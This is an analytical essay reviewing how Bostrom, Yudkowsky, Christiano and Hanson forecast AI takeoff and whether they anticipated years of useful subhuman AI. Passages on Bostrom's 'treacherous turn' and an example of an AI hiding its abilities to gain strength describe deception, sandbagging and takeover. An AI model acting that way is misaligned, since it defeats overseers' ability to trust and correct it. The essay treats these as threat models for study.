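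This is close to how companies came to build language models. The models read a large part of the internet while they were still far below human level, and their developers bought more hardware long before they had anything close to human-level AI to run on it. Some of the gains that Bostrom expected during takeoff therefore came earlier. That makes AI before human level more capable than he had reason to expect, and leaves less room for a sudden jump afterwards. The comment was an objection to one step of an argument, not a forecast of products or customers, but of all the passages discussed here, it comes closest to describing how AI actually developed.

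Grace used Google to illustrate the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its staff's time and makes its next improvements about 0.05 per cent faster. In 2014 the search engine was very useful to the public but contributed almost nothing to its own improvement. An AI could be useful in the same way for decades without approaching takeoff.

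Bostrom's equation also gives a rough idea of where the crossover should lie. If people contribute effort H, AI contributes effort A and recalcitrance is R, progress runs at (H + A)/R. At the crossover A equals H, so progress is 2H/R, twice what people would manage alone if R has not changed. If AI help explained all of the roughly doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, the company would already be at about the crossover.

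Bostrom drew his curve reaching human level before the crossover, although Grace thought he probably meant the shape as an example. Anthropic's estimate suggests that AI may do half the work of improving AI while it is still subhuman. That reading may give Claude too much credit, because people still direct much of what it does. But if it is even partly right, the last years of subhuman AI matter more to takeoff than Bostrom's diagram suggests.

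Grace was unconvinced by the chapter for another reason. She agreed that people would put more effort into a promising AI project, but that happens to many projects. To overtake the rest of the world, a project would have to produce more useful inputs for itself than everyone else could provide, and she thought Bostrom had not shown why an AI project should manage that.

### Bostrom's decades of mostly safe machines

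Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells a story about how people might come to trust AI before it turns on them. The story, which appears in full in the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, contains more about useful subhuman AI than anything else in this literature before 2018.

The scenario begins with AI becoming gradually more capable "over the coming years and decades" and more widely used. AI drives trains and cars, works in factories and homes, and controls military vehicles. Most of this goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians, and investigators find that the AI made an error of judgment.

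The accidents start a public debate. Some people want tighter regulation, others want smarter machines that make fewer mistakes, and a few predict catastrophe. The industry keeps growing. As the cars get smarter they crash less, and as the weapons aim better they do less unintended damage. People conclude from good data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

Meanwhile a group of researchers is making progress with general machine intelligence. They have a *seed AI*, a machine that can improve itself, and they test it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. Its behaviour gets more reassuring as they make it more intelligent.

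By now anyone who still objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists have repeatedly been wrong, large industries depend on AI, and distinguished scientists have built careers on it. The researchers are excited about a machine their field has been working towards for most of a century, and after it passes every test, they let it out and it destroys us.

Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to pursue its own goals without us. The AI may have been pretending all along in order to gain strength, but Bostrom warned against reading the idea so narrowly. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might at first do so in the ordinary way, without any deceit, because it knows no other. Later it might work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

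The story touches on all three questions about foresight. In it, AI is in use for years or decades before takeoff, is valuable to a large part of the public, and mostly behaves well. The passage is evidence against the claim that writers on superintelligence expected no useful AI before takeoff.

However, Bostrom introduced the successes of automation with the words "We may suppose". He told the story to illustrate how sensible people could talk themselves into a fatal mistake, and he put no probability on the years leading up to it. But he would hardly have based one of his main warnings on a period he thought unlikely, so a long stretch of useful AI probably would not have surprised him. The story is consistent with what has happened since 2022 and is fairly close to a prediction of it.

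The machines in the story are a poor match, though. Bostrom's public gets cars, robots and weapons, each built for its own job. General intelligence comes from a separate project, and the public never uses it before the researchers release it. Since 2022, companies have sold their most general systems to anyone with a credit card, and the same companies hope to develop those systems into AGI. Hundreds of millions of people have therefore had years of experience with the relevant line of machines, whereas Bostrom's public has experience only with their distant relatives. (How much their good behaviour proves is a separate dispute.)

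The AI that tries to please its sponsor is a better match. While it is still limited, Bostrom wrote, "It gives helpful answers to questions; it exhibits a delightful personality; it makes money." That describes a commercial chatbot very well. But Bostrom's AI serves one sponsor, and he did not say whether this stage lasts a week or twenty years. The sentence is an aside in an example about badly specified goals.

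Bostrom's division between useful narrow machines and a distant general one was common at the time. Scientific American's 2015 article *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* explicitly predicted that narrow AI, which can do particular human tasks, would "permeate society" within a decade. The article also predicted that driverless cars and trucks would become the norm and that society would struggle with unemployment and inequality. It described general AI, with the abilities of an ordinary person, as still far away.

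The forecast was right that AI would spread within ten years, but the order of events was different. Conversational AI reached the mass market before driverless trucks did. The forecast's examples of things an ordinary person can do but AI was nowhere near doing included driving a car, skiing down a mountain and holding a conversation. A reader in 2015 could have expected plenty of useful AI and still been astonished by ChatGPT.

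### Ordinary automation and the fire alarm

In his 2013 essay "Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ", Yudkowsky used hot dogs to explain the standard economic view of ordinary automation. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so that thirty units of labour make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, some workers move to making buns. Everyone still has a job, and the same thirty units now make fifteen of each.

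Yudkowsky thought AI would break this pattern only if it rose steadily and broadly past the abilities of more and more people, until there was nothing they could do more cheaply. He associated that scenario with Hanson and did not regard it as inevitable. So in 2013 he took it for granted that weak AI could be useful, and thought the economy could absorb it. But the essay is about jobs, and it contains no forecast of how long such AI would last or how general it would be.

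In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky returned to what people would notice before AGI. He started from a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room where students are filling in forms. Students respond 75 per cent of the time when alone but much less often in a group. He explained that people in a group worry more about looking foolish than about wasting effort. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is.

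Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. There might be impressive results, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant. He expected more breakthroughs and perhaps more money and enthusiasm. But after each breakthrough, researchers would still not know how many more they needed.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence was that "key technological developments still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to many of the scientists involved. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Three years before Fermi ran a chain reaction in uranium, he was 90 per cent sure it was impossible. A commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the commenter had been alive. Yudkowsky had picked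 cases in which experts were too pessimistic, and cases in which they were too optimistic would be easy to find.

The essay is consistent with years of useful AI, because a popular product would be one more ambiguous sign for people to argue about. It also fits the disagreement in late 2026 about how close the danger is. But Yudkowsky was writing about what people would believe, and he did not forecast that they would use AI every day. The breakthroughs he had in mind were research results, and he did not tie them to any particular kind of system.

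Readers could also take Yudkowsky's advice as a reason to expect little warning. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay with its closing argument, that people who wait for agreement will "not act at all until after it’s essentially over, in the average case". The public has now been able to try the technology for at least four years. Readers who expected AGI to arrive without warning were reading more into the essay than Yudkowsky wrote, but he had given them little reason to expect anything like ChatGPT first.

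## Christiano's 2018 argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on 24 February 2018, four months after Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay. It deals directly with the period before superintelligent AI, which earlier writers had mostly skipped. Christiano thought that he and believers in a fast takeoff largely agreed about what would happen once such AI existed, but disagreed about what would happen before then. He expected that weaker AI would already have radically changed the world by the time people made their decisions about AGI. He understood his opponents to picture a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

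Christiano accepted the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2013 report, that AI will help to build better AI and that runaway growth will follow. His only disagreement was that he thought years of visible acceleration would probably come first. His essay argues for this view but does not list predictions that had failed. Christiano said he did not really understand the case for a fast takeoff, and he wrote partly to get somebody to explain it.

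Yudkowsky took three and a half years to reply. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes MIRI's explanation that its researchers had other priorities and that their silence did not mean they agreed. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage, and that night he and Christiano argued about it for two hours. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November, a year before ChatGPT. So it is a good record of what each of them expected when GPT-3 existed but few people outside the field had used it.

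### A worse version comes first

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version, because that is easier. He also argued that the worse version would still change the world enormously, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. If both claims are right, the world will be very different by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives. Christiano thought history supported this pattern well, and he named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

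Christiano also argued that investors were very unlikely to pass up the profits from a weaker AI that could be built first. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits.

To make the claim testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now grows a little under 3 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. He likewise expected output to double in eight years (9 per cent a year) before it doubled in two (41 per cent). He chose output because it is a simple measure and he thought it a good indicator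 of other large effects, including military ones.

The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise, as one reader noticed, the prediction could hardly fail, because if output doubles in a year, it has normally also doubled over the four years that include it. The prediction therefore requires growth to pick up well before the one-year doubling. If output grows by 3 per cent a year for three years, it rises by only 9 per cent in total, and it would then have to grow by another 83 per cent in the fourth year, which is nearly a one-year doubling.

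Christiano thought that "merely very powerful" AI might bring economic growth of 50 per cent a year, and that some years would pass before growth reached 100 per cent. In the discussion under the essay, he asked whether an economy that doubles in 16 years, then 8, then 4, then 2, is taking off over decades or over years. On that path, growth averages about 4 per cent a year during the first doubling and 9 per cent during the second, so people would have 24 years of unusual growth before the four-year doubling began.

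In a page for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for historical cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One near miss began in 1300. World output doubled over the next 300 years but had not doubled over the previous 1,200. Kokotajlo did not count the case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and had fallen between 1100 and 1300. A slump can thus make ordinary growth look like a sudden break. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2021, when he wanted any bet on 10 per cent growth to exclude a rebound from the pandemic.

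Yudkowsky thought his side would pass or fail this test very easily. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the latter. He expected growth to stay around 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. He also objected to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. That is true if both sides agree on the date of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect large effects later.

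### From technology to impact

Yudkowsky agreed that somebody would build a worse version first, though he called such statements "true, but not the way the person visualized them". He noted that an hour before Fermi's pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, but it produced no useful power. He also noted that the Wright brothers built earlier prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent more slowly. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, somebody could point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed it, perhaps including GPT-3. He thought GPT-3 was not transforming society because it was below the threshold for doing so.

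Yudkowsky's main objection was that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. Better technology has to make the AI more capable, and that capability then has to change the world. Progress at either step may be uneven. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a few new ideas to existing methods but broke the trend in Go performance. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. No company with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas has a tenth of Amazon's value.

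Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Somebody later finds the right measure and discovers that the rate of growth was constant throughout.

These examples refute any general rule that smooth technical progress has smooth effects. They are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because Yudkowsky chose striking cases, and Christiano could have answered with chess engines, ships and computers, which improved gradually. Christiano also explained AlphaGo by saying that computer Go had been a small field in which a single programmer could lead, until a large company put a team on it. He expected far fewer jumps where many companies were already spending heavily,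 because they would have found the easy improvements. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that much important technology comes from the edge of a large field. The world spent a great deal on transport before the Wright brothers and on weapons before the atomic bomb, but very little of it on aeroplanes or fission. He argued that AI could attract a trillion dollars and the decisive prototype could still come from a small project at the edge of the field. He conceded that AGI might instead come from extending work that had already made people rich, with dozens of competitors pursuing it. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that AGI would emerge at the centre of that commercial boom.

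Since 2022 the leading developers have mostly pursued the same approach, competing to build larger and better language models. That favours Christiano's picture of how AI would develop before takeoff. It cannot show what sort of system will take off, and Yudkowsky's prototype could still come from another approach.

Nuclear weapons are hard to fit into Christiano's argument because slightly less than a critical mass of uranium does not make a slightly weaker bomb. He admitted that he would be largely persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were nearly as strong as those for a jump in nuclear weapons. So the dispute depends on whether intelligence has anything like a critical mass, and our own species is the best candidate for evidence that it does.

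### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff came from comparing chimpanzees with humans. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built nothing like a nuclear plant. If AI develops in the same way, developers might have the equivalent of a chimpanzee, which nobody would pay for, and soon afterwards the equivalent of a human.

The transition could be very short. Astral Codex Ten calculates that animals have been evolving for roughly 500 million years, and that our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived seven million years ago. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956, is about one year. The blogger calls this comparison forced, and there is no good reason to expect evolution and computer science to advance on proportional timescales.

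Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because natural selection did not optimize them for usefulness. It favoured traits that helped them survive and reproduce, and a talent for science or for accumulating knowledge did not help much with that in their circumstances. A fairly simple change that improved those talents may therefore have been available long before selection favoured it. AI companies want their products to be useful and constantly look for such changes. Christiano thought that an AI comparable to a chimpanzee, but built to be useful, would look nothing like a real chimpanzee and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

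Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have opened the department at the start, so its sales would have grown with its products.

Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees were useless because they lacked generality. To build a nuclear plant, a species must master physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which its ancestors needed. Evolution selected humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain turned out to work for these other fields too. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so he concluded that some fairly small change must open up many fields at once. AI researchers might find a similar change, whatever products they are trying to sell.

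Christiano had written that if generality was so useful, companies would look for it. Yudkowsky accepted that this made some difference. He agreed that people were trying to make AI general and that GPT-3 was already broader than an animal at a similar stage, but he called its generality "weirdly shallow". He attributed this to *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which adjusts a model slightly after each error and so can absorb huge numbers of simple patterns.

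In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader said that two questions divide Christiano and Yudkowsky. The first is whether simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at accumulating culture, and the second is whether people will keep finding and using all the simple, powerful changes to their AIs. The reader argued that if there were no simple changes for chimpanzees, our ancestors must have crossed a real threshold, and larger neural networks might cross one too. Another reader thought there obviously were such changes, since humans had evolved, and that the important question was whether AI developers would overlook simple changes to their AIs.

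Over the past four years, developers have found ways to sell language models that Yudkowsky considered shallow, and have improved them in the directions that customers pay for. This is what one would expect from Christiano's account of chimpanzees, so the comparison between chimpanzees and humans has turned out to be a poor guide to how useful early AI would be. Yudkowsky's argument that a small change can open up many fields is unaffected, because it doesn't predict when anyone will find such a change. Before ChatGPT's release, Astral Codex Ten had also concluded that Christiano had shown the chimpanzee example deserved little weight.

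### A missing ingredient and a threshold of universality

Several other arguments for a fast takeoff suppose that AI lacks one important thing. Christiano considered the argument that it lacks a *secret sauce*, a key insight without which AI stays weak. He thought that technologies had rarely depended on such an insight and that past AI applications had needed few of them, and he saw no reason for AGI to be different. Yudkowsky offered the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a counterexample. Christiano replied that the transformer helped significantly on the tasks of its day but did not produce a huge jump compared with continuing to build larger models.

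One reader of the 2018 essay suggested a more precise kind of missing ingredient. Programmers sometimes solve a problem with a method whose running time rises much too steeply as the problem grows. A better algorithm can make typical cases a hundred times faster, and if enough hardware is already available, the effects arrive all at once. Christiano asked for an example with significant economic impact, and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff and that a common pattern would probably change his mind. The reader could offer only an unpublished result of his own, which he did not expect to be commercially important.

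Another version concerns *universality*, the ability to keep learning and improving in any field without a fixed ceiling. If AI is weak until it becomes universal and almost unlimited afterwards, takeoff could begin at that point. Christiano answered that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive AI to get it early. The first universal AIs would then be weak and would improve over time. He suspected that people could already build one but had not because it would be too slow to be worth having.

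Yudkowsky found it quite plausible that the first general AI would have a simpler brain than a chimpanzee's. But he argued that Christiano needed to show that some AI would be general enough to double the world economy in four years and still not general enough to build a far more dangerous successor. He asked why no other company would produce that successor during the four years. He added that a primitive general AI might learn very fast from data, as Go programs do, or run 100 times larger as soon as somebody bought 100 times the hardware.

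This is Yudkowsky's best point against the test, because it distinguishes useful AI from transformative AI. Christiano's arguments make it likely that weaker AI will be useful, and language models have borne this out. His arguments give less support to the claim that AI will first become useful enough to bring growth of 19 per cent a year and then remain at that stage for four years.

Yudkowsky allowed for intermediate systems, writing that people might build "things other than humans first" and that these might "hang around for a few years". If GPT-3 counted as one, he added, "that clock has already started for all the good it does". This comes very close to describing the years since, except that he expected such systems to do little good.

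### Deployment and regulation

In 2018, companies took a long time to deploy AI, while a very powerful AI might spread through the economy almost at once. A shift from slow to fast deployment could make AI's effects appear suddenly. But Christiano expected AI of intermediate ability to take an intermediate length of time to deploy.

Yudkowsky thought most of the delay came from governments and large organisations. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients do not get it noticeably sooner, because approval takes far longer. An AI that could build houses cheaply would still need permission to build them. Flawless translation might come years before AGI without changing trade barriers or immigration laws. But an AI strong enough to kill everyone would not seek permission. On this view, the economy can stay on its usual path while AI steadily becomes more capable, then change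 abruptly.

In the conversation, Christiano said AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some countries might refuse to build them but found it hard to believe that all of them would. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world already rejected open borders, and that governments copied each other's mistakes with remarkable precision.

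Yudkowsky's argument from regulation fits the continued absence of any AI boom in world growth, but it is a poor guide to how many people would use AI. A chatbot can be released without a permit, so hundreds of millions of people could start using one before regulators decided how to treat it. He had noticed this himself, and said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as an artificial companion or Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing code.

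Yudkowsky also expected laboratory prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, and he thought some AIs might hide their abilities. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon. Its best strategy is to appear unimpressive for a year. Its abilities grow smoothly, but its owners see slow progress and then a catastrophe. The AI could still be useful before then, because a deceptive AI that wants to stay in operation has a reason to do useful work.

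### AI that is mediocre at improving AI

Christiano gave the argument from self-improvement the same kind of answer as the others. He argued that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and before that, AI that helps slightly. Each step would speed up research, but none would have to produce a sudden jump in capability.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work that way, since a nuclear pile behaves completely differently at k = 0.999 and at k = 1.001. He accepted that mediocre self-improvers would come first, but thought "first" might mean a month earlier, or an hour. Humans had been mediocre at improving their own thinking for 10,000 years, which is hardly any time on the scale of evolution.

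Yudkowsky was right about the mathematics, but it also supports Christiano's argument in part. By the earlier formula, 1/(1 − k), an AI with k = 0.999 multiplies its engineers' work by a thousand. A system just below the threshold would therefore be far from mediocre, though much of its benefit would arrive only after many rounds of improvement. People would miss these effects if k rose from a low value to above 1 in less time than those rounds take. So the argument again depends on how fast k rises, and neither man had a measurement of that.

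Christiano asked when AI would overtake human researchers. Suppose people improve AI at a steady rate of 1 and AI's own contribution doubles every year. When AI contributes as much as people do, the total rate is 2. A year earlier it was 1.5, and a year before that 1.25, so the acceleration is visible for some time. If AI's contribution doubled every week instead, the total would go from 1.06 to 2 in four weeks. Christiano saw no reason for AI to be far behind people while its contribution was doubling every year, and to pass them only once it was doubling every ten seconds. He expected AI's impact to be doubling in roughly a year, rather than in weeks, when it overtook people.

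Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough for this to mean much. He asked whether a narrow program that helped design chips, and so halved the time needed to write a research paper, would satisfy Christiano's condition. Christiano said the program would count if it doubled what the whole field achieved. The next doubling of the pace might then take six months, and the one after that three. These figures were only illustrative, but if the pattern continued, all the later doublings would happen within a year.

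METR found that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast in October 2026. That comes close to the milestone Christiano described, though he meant the whole field and METR studied one company. Agents were also writing most of Anthropic's code by then. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that AI doing all AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. So far, AI has been taking over the work gradually, as Christiano expected it to do before that point.

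Astral Codex Ten made a similar judgment in 2022, when Codex was the main example. Some laboratories rely on interns for much of their work but still need a brilliant professor for a few problems, so there must be levels of ability at which an AI can do two-thirds of the research but not all of it. The blogger thought a fast takeoff would require a tool that helps a little, then a wide gap where better technology brings no benefit, and then superintelligence. Coding agents since then have shown no sign of such a gap below the present level, though there could still be one above it.

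### What each view suggested about the years after 2022

Christiano had no fixed date in mind, but he expected AI to become gradually more useful in many industries and to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. "Crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, would speed up programming a great deal before the end, and he expected investment to rise quickly. He guessed that Codex might soon be worth under $10 million a year and then double in value every year. After five doublings it would still be worth under $320 million a year, so he was not counting on a sudden commercial success. He thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions much closer to takeoff.

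Yudkowsky's predictions were less specific, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim credit for surprises he had never predicted. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. But trillions of dollars invested in AI on the basis of trillions in revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" to him, and growth of 10 per cent a year because of AI would have sounded much more like Christiano's world than his.

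Near the end of the conversation, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether it would surprise him if, ten years later, AI was a pretty big deal but there was still no AGI. "Mildly but not too surprising," Yudkowsky replied. He suggested that by then there might be self-driving cars, a far better Codex, and a hundred-billion-dollar industry of artificial companions that ran on GPT-6 and caused a moral panic. So a year before ChatGPT, he allowed for a decade of commercially important AI without takeoff. He also expected the people running an early AI to be pleased with its behaviour.

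Christiano therefore predicted a period of useful but subhuman AI. Yudkowsky's view allowed for one, though a long one would have mildly surprised him. Christiano deserves more credit for the 2018 essay than for the conversation, because by September 2021 both men had seen GPT-3 and Codex. In 2018, when there was no general language model that many people might have wanted to use, he already thought weaker AI would probably matter a great deal.

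After the debate, other people's opinions shifted towards Yudkowsky, although Christiano had more clearly expected what happened next. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of Christiano's slow takeoff at 69 per cent, about four points lower than before. In a small survey on a scale from 1, strongly for Christiano, to 9, strongly for Yudkowsky, the median moved from 5 to 7.

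But Christiano also expected weaker AI to have *radically transformed* the world before AGI, and four years of chatbots and coding agents have not done that, at least as measured by world output, his own barometer. He told Yudkowsky that his prediction would be wrong if AI had started rebuilding the solar system by 2025, and the same is now true of 2027. If an AI took off next year and doubled world output within months, there would have been no four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, even though hundreds of millions of people had been using weaker AI for years.

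## How the forecasts from these debates have scored

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent part of 2021 looking for something they disagreed about that would happen soon enough to check, but found very little. The older debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is easier to score because its first posts were already fifteen years old by 2023. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published that year, 1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, assessed who had been right.

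### Scoring a 700-page debate

The review covers only the debate book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, which contains their 2008 blog posts, a 2011 live debate at the trading firm Jane Street, and later summaries, including Yudkowsky's 2013 report. Using one book makes it harder to pick out only a person's best or worst guesses, and each man provides a baseline for the other. The review gives page numbers for most of its quotations.

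Hanson and Yudkowsky attached few dates or probabilities to their claims, so the reviewer imagined one person who had believed Hanson and another who had believed Yudkowsky, and asked who would have been more surprised by later events. This makes it possible to score vague remarks, but someone still has to judge how surprised each imaginary person would have been.

The reviewer skimmed parts of the book and admitted that major statements might be missing. The review also covers only topics on which strong evidence had arrived by 2023, so it leaves out the main dispute, which is whether takeoff will be fast and local. None of the scored predictions is about how long people would use subhuman AI or how useful they would find it, so they bear only indirectly on whether anyone should have expected ChatGPT.

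1a3orn found five predictions fairly easy to call, giving two to Yudkowsky and three to Hanson, and left two other topics undecided. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear Hanson win. Two of Hanson's three points are for nearly the same prediction, so a draw seems about right to me on these five alone.

### Cyc and brain emulation

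Hanson's clearest mistake concerned Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson thought its size and scope were spectacular and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance of success. He proposed a test: replace every English name in a program with a random string and see what the program can still do. He said Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would keep only a little logic and perhaps the ability to count. Leading language models have not needed Cyc's database, and by 2011 Hanson acknowledged that it might hold too little knowledge or the wrong kind.

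A correct forecast about Cyc would not have led anyone to expect ChatGPT. Yudkowsky objected that repeating English statements is not knowledge, but developers later got surprisingly far by training models to predict English text. Hanson liked Cyc because he thought AIs learned slowly for lack of knowledge, and that reasoning fits language models better than it fits Cyc.

The second point for Yudkowsky concerns *whole brain emulation*, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running the copy on a computer. Hanson thought this slightly more likely to arrive before hand-programmed AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. Both were very unsure about dates, so the reviewer treated the result as weak evidence. The result matters a little for the period before takeoff, because if emulation had come first, people might never have had years of useful subhuman AI. A working emulation would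 start at about human level, and a half-working scan would probably be of little use to customers.

### Whether AIs can share what they learn

Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble exchanging knowledge. Even two with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He expected them to have the same trouble sharing improvements to their code, and he thought this would help one project pull ahead of the rest. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on a standard one, after which sharing becomes easier.

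1a3orn scored both predictions in Hanson's favor. Most of the field had settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. An improvement to the transformer could help with speech, images and text. People also reused parts of trained networks in new systems, and could merge two variants of an image generator by averaging their weights.

Christiano disagreed about knowledge, writing in the comments that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. He said Yudkowsky's view suggests this, while it would be very surprising on Hanson's. Other readers pointed out that averaging works between networks that share a starting point and their early training, which most large language models do not. One reader answered that training a model on another model's output had already become a common way to transfer skills.

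I think Hanson clearly wins on methods, but whether AIs will exchange knowledge is still an open question. The reviewer explained that AIs in 2023 were not independent enough to trade anything themselves. That explanation is weaker now that agents write most of Anthropic's code and can pass text and programs to one another. But people also share knowledge this way, so it does not show that two AIs can directly combine what they have learned.

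The spread of methods is more relevant to ChatGPT. If a useful discovery soon reaches competitors, several companies are likely to have similar systems and look for customers at about the same time. A project whose discoveries work only in its own AI has less competition and less reason to release anything early. On this point, Hanson's readers would have been better prepared for the market since 2022.

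### How much computing power AI needs

Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. He expected better algorithms to matter much more than additional hardware. Hanson thought that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods on a larger scale, and that future superintelligences would depend mainly on vast knowledge and computing resources.

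The reviewer considered this Yudkowsky's most important error. People usually date the boom in neural networks to 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet ran mostly familiar techniques on graphics chips, which made a much larger network practical. From then until 2020, according to the review, the computing power used in training doubled every six months. Eight years of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 65,000.

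Several readers thought this understated the importance of algorithms. One guessed that researchers in 2008 who were given modern chips without any instructions would still have needed many years to produce something like GPT-3. If they were given the recipe for a small GPT model instead, the reader thought, they might have got it working within a year on hardware they could build. Another reader noted that a trained language model can run on a laptop, so thinking may need little computing power even if learning needs a lot. The reviewer replied that models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the best ones, and that a human-level mind would presumably need to keep learning.

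More recent figures make the verdict less one-sided. If gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, recent growth in computing power accounts for about 40 to 60 per cent of the combined growth, measured in doublings, across the range of algorithmic gains that Cunningham and colleagues collected. So algorithms matter roughly as much as Yudkowsky's defenders said. This doesn't support his desktop estimate, though, because developers found many of the better algorithms by running experiments on very large computers.

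The verdict on computing power is the most relevant to the years before takeoff. A small group with no customers can build an AI that needs only one clever idea and a desktop computer. But when each new model needs far more chips than the last, its developer has to raise money, and selling the current model is an obvious way to do that. Hanson did not use this reasoning to predict a product like ChatGPT, but someone who shared his view of hardware could have come fairly close.

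### Human knowledge and simple designs

Hanson and Yudkowsky both distinguished a mind's *architecture*, meaning its design, from its *content*, the knowledge and skills it has accumulated. Hanson thought content from human civilisation would matter enormously to AI, while Yudkowsky thought an AI with the right architecture could skip much of it.

1a3orn left undecided how much AI needs to learn from human work, and thought the answer depended on which kind of system would lead to more general AI. Go programs had learned without human games, as Yudkowsky's view suggests. But GPT-4 learned from a large part of everything people have written, and the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 authors for its section on data, more than for its section on architecture.

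Christiano would have scored this point for Hanson, because in 2023 the systems closest to being useful relied on imitating human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge. The first half of that argument still looks right, since these models are still built on human writing. The second half is now dated. Companies also use reinforcement learning, which does not rely on imitation, and Claude's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if correct, is new knowledge. Such models seem to start from human content without necessarily being limited by it.

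It also helps to explain why they found so many users. A model trained on human writing can answer people's questions in their language, while an AI that worked everything out for itself might be just as intelligent but hard to sell.

The other undecided topic is whether simple designs work across many fields. Language models are evidence for Yudkowsky's view that they do, since one fairly simple network can write a contract, explain a disease and fix a program. Hanson had expected the economy to need many separate tools. One reader argued that Hanson's view implied this kind of AI could hardly work at all, because every skill would need its own engineering.

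Yudkowsky claimed that a few deep insights, perhaps ten, separated AI from human level, while Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small ones. A simple design can still take a thousand small improvements to get right, and the reviewer thought recent progress looked more like that. Which of them forecast better depends on how one reads the dispute.

Someone who believed Hanson could therefore have expected AI products, but not a general program that helps with almost everything. Someone who believed Yudkowsky could have expected such a program, but had little reason to think a weak one would be on sale for years.

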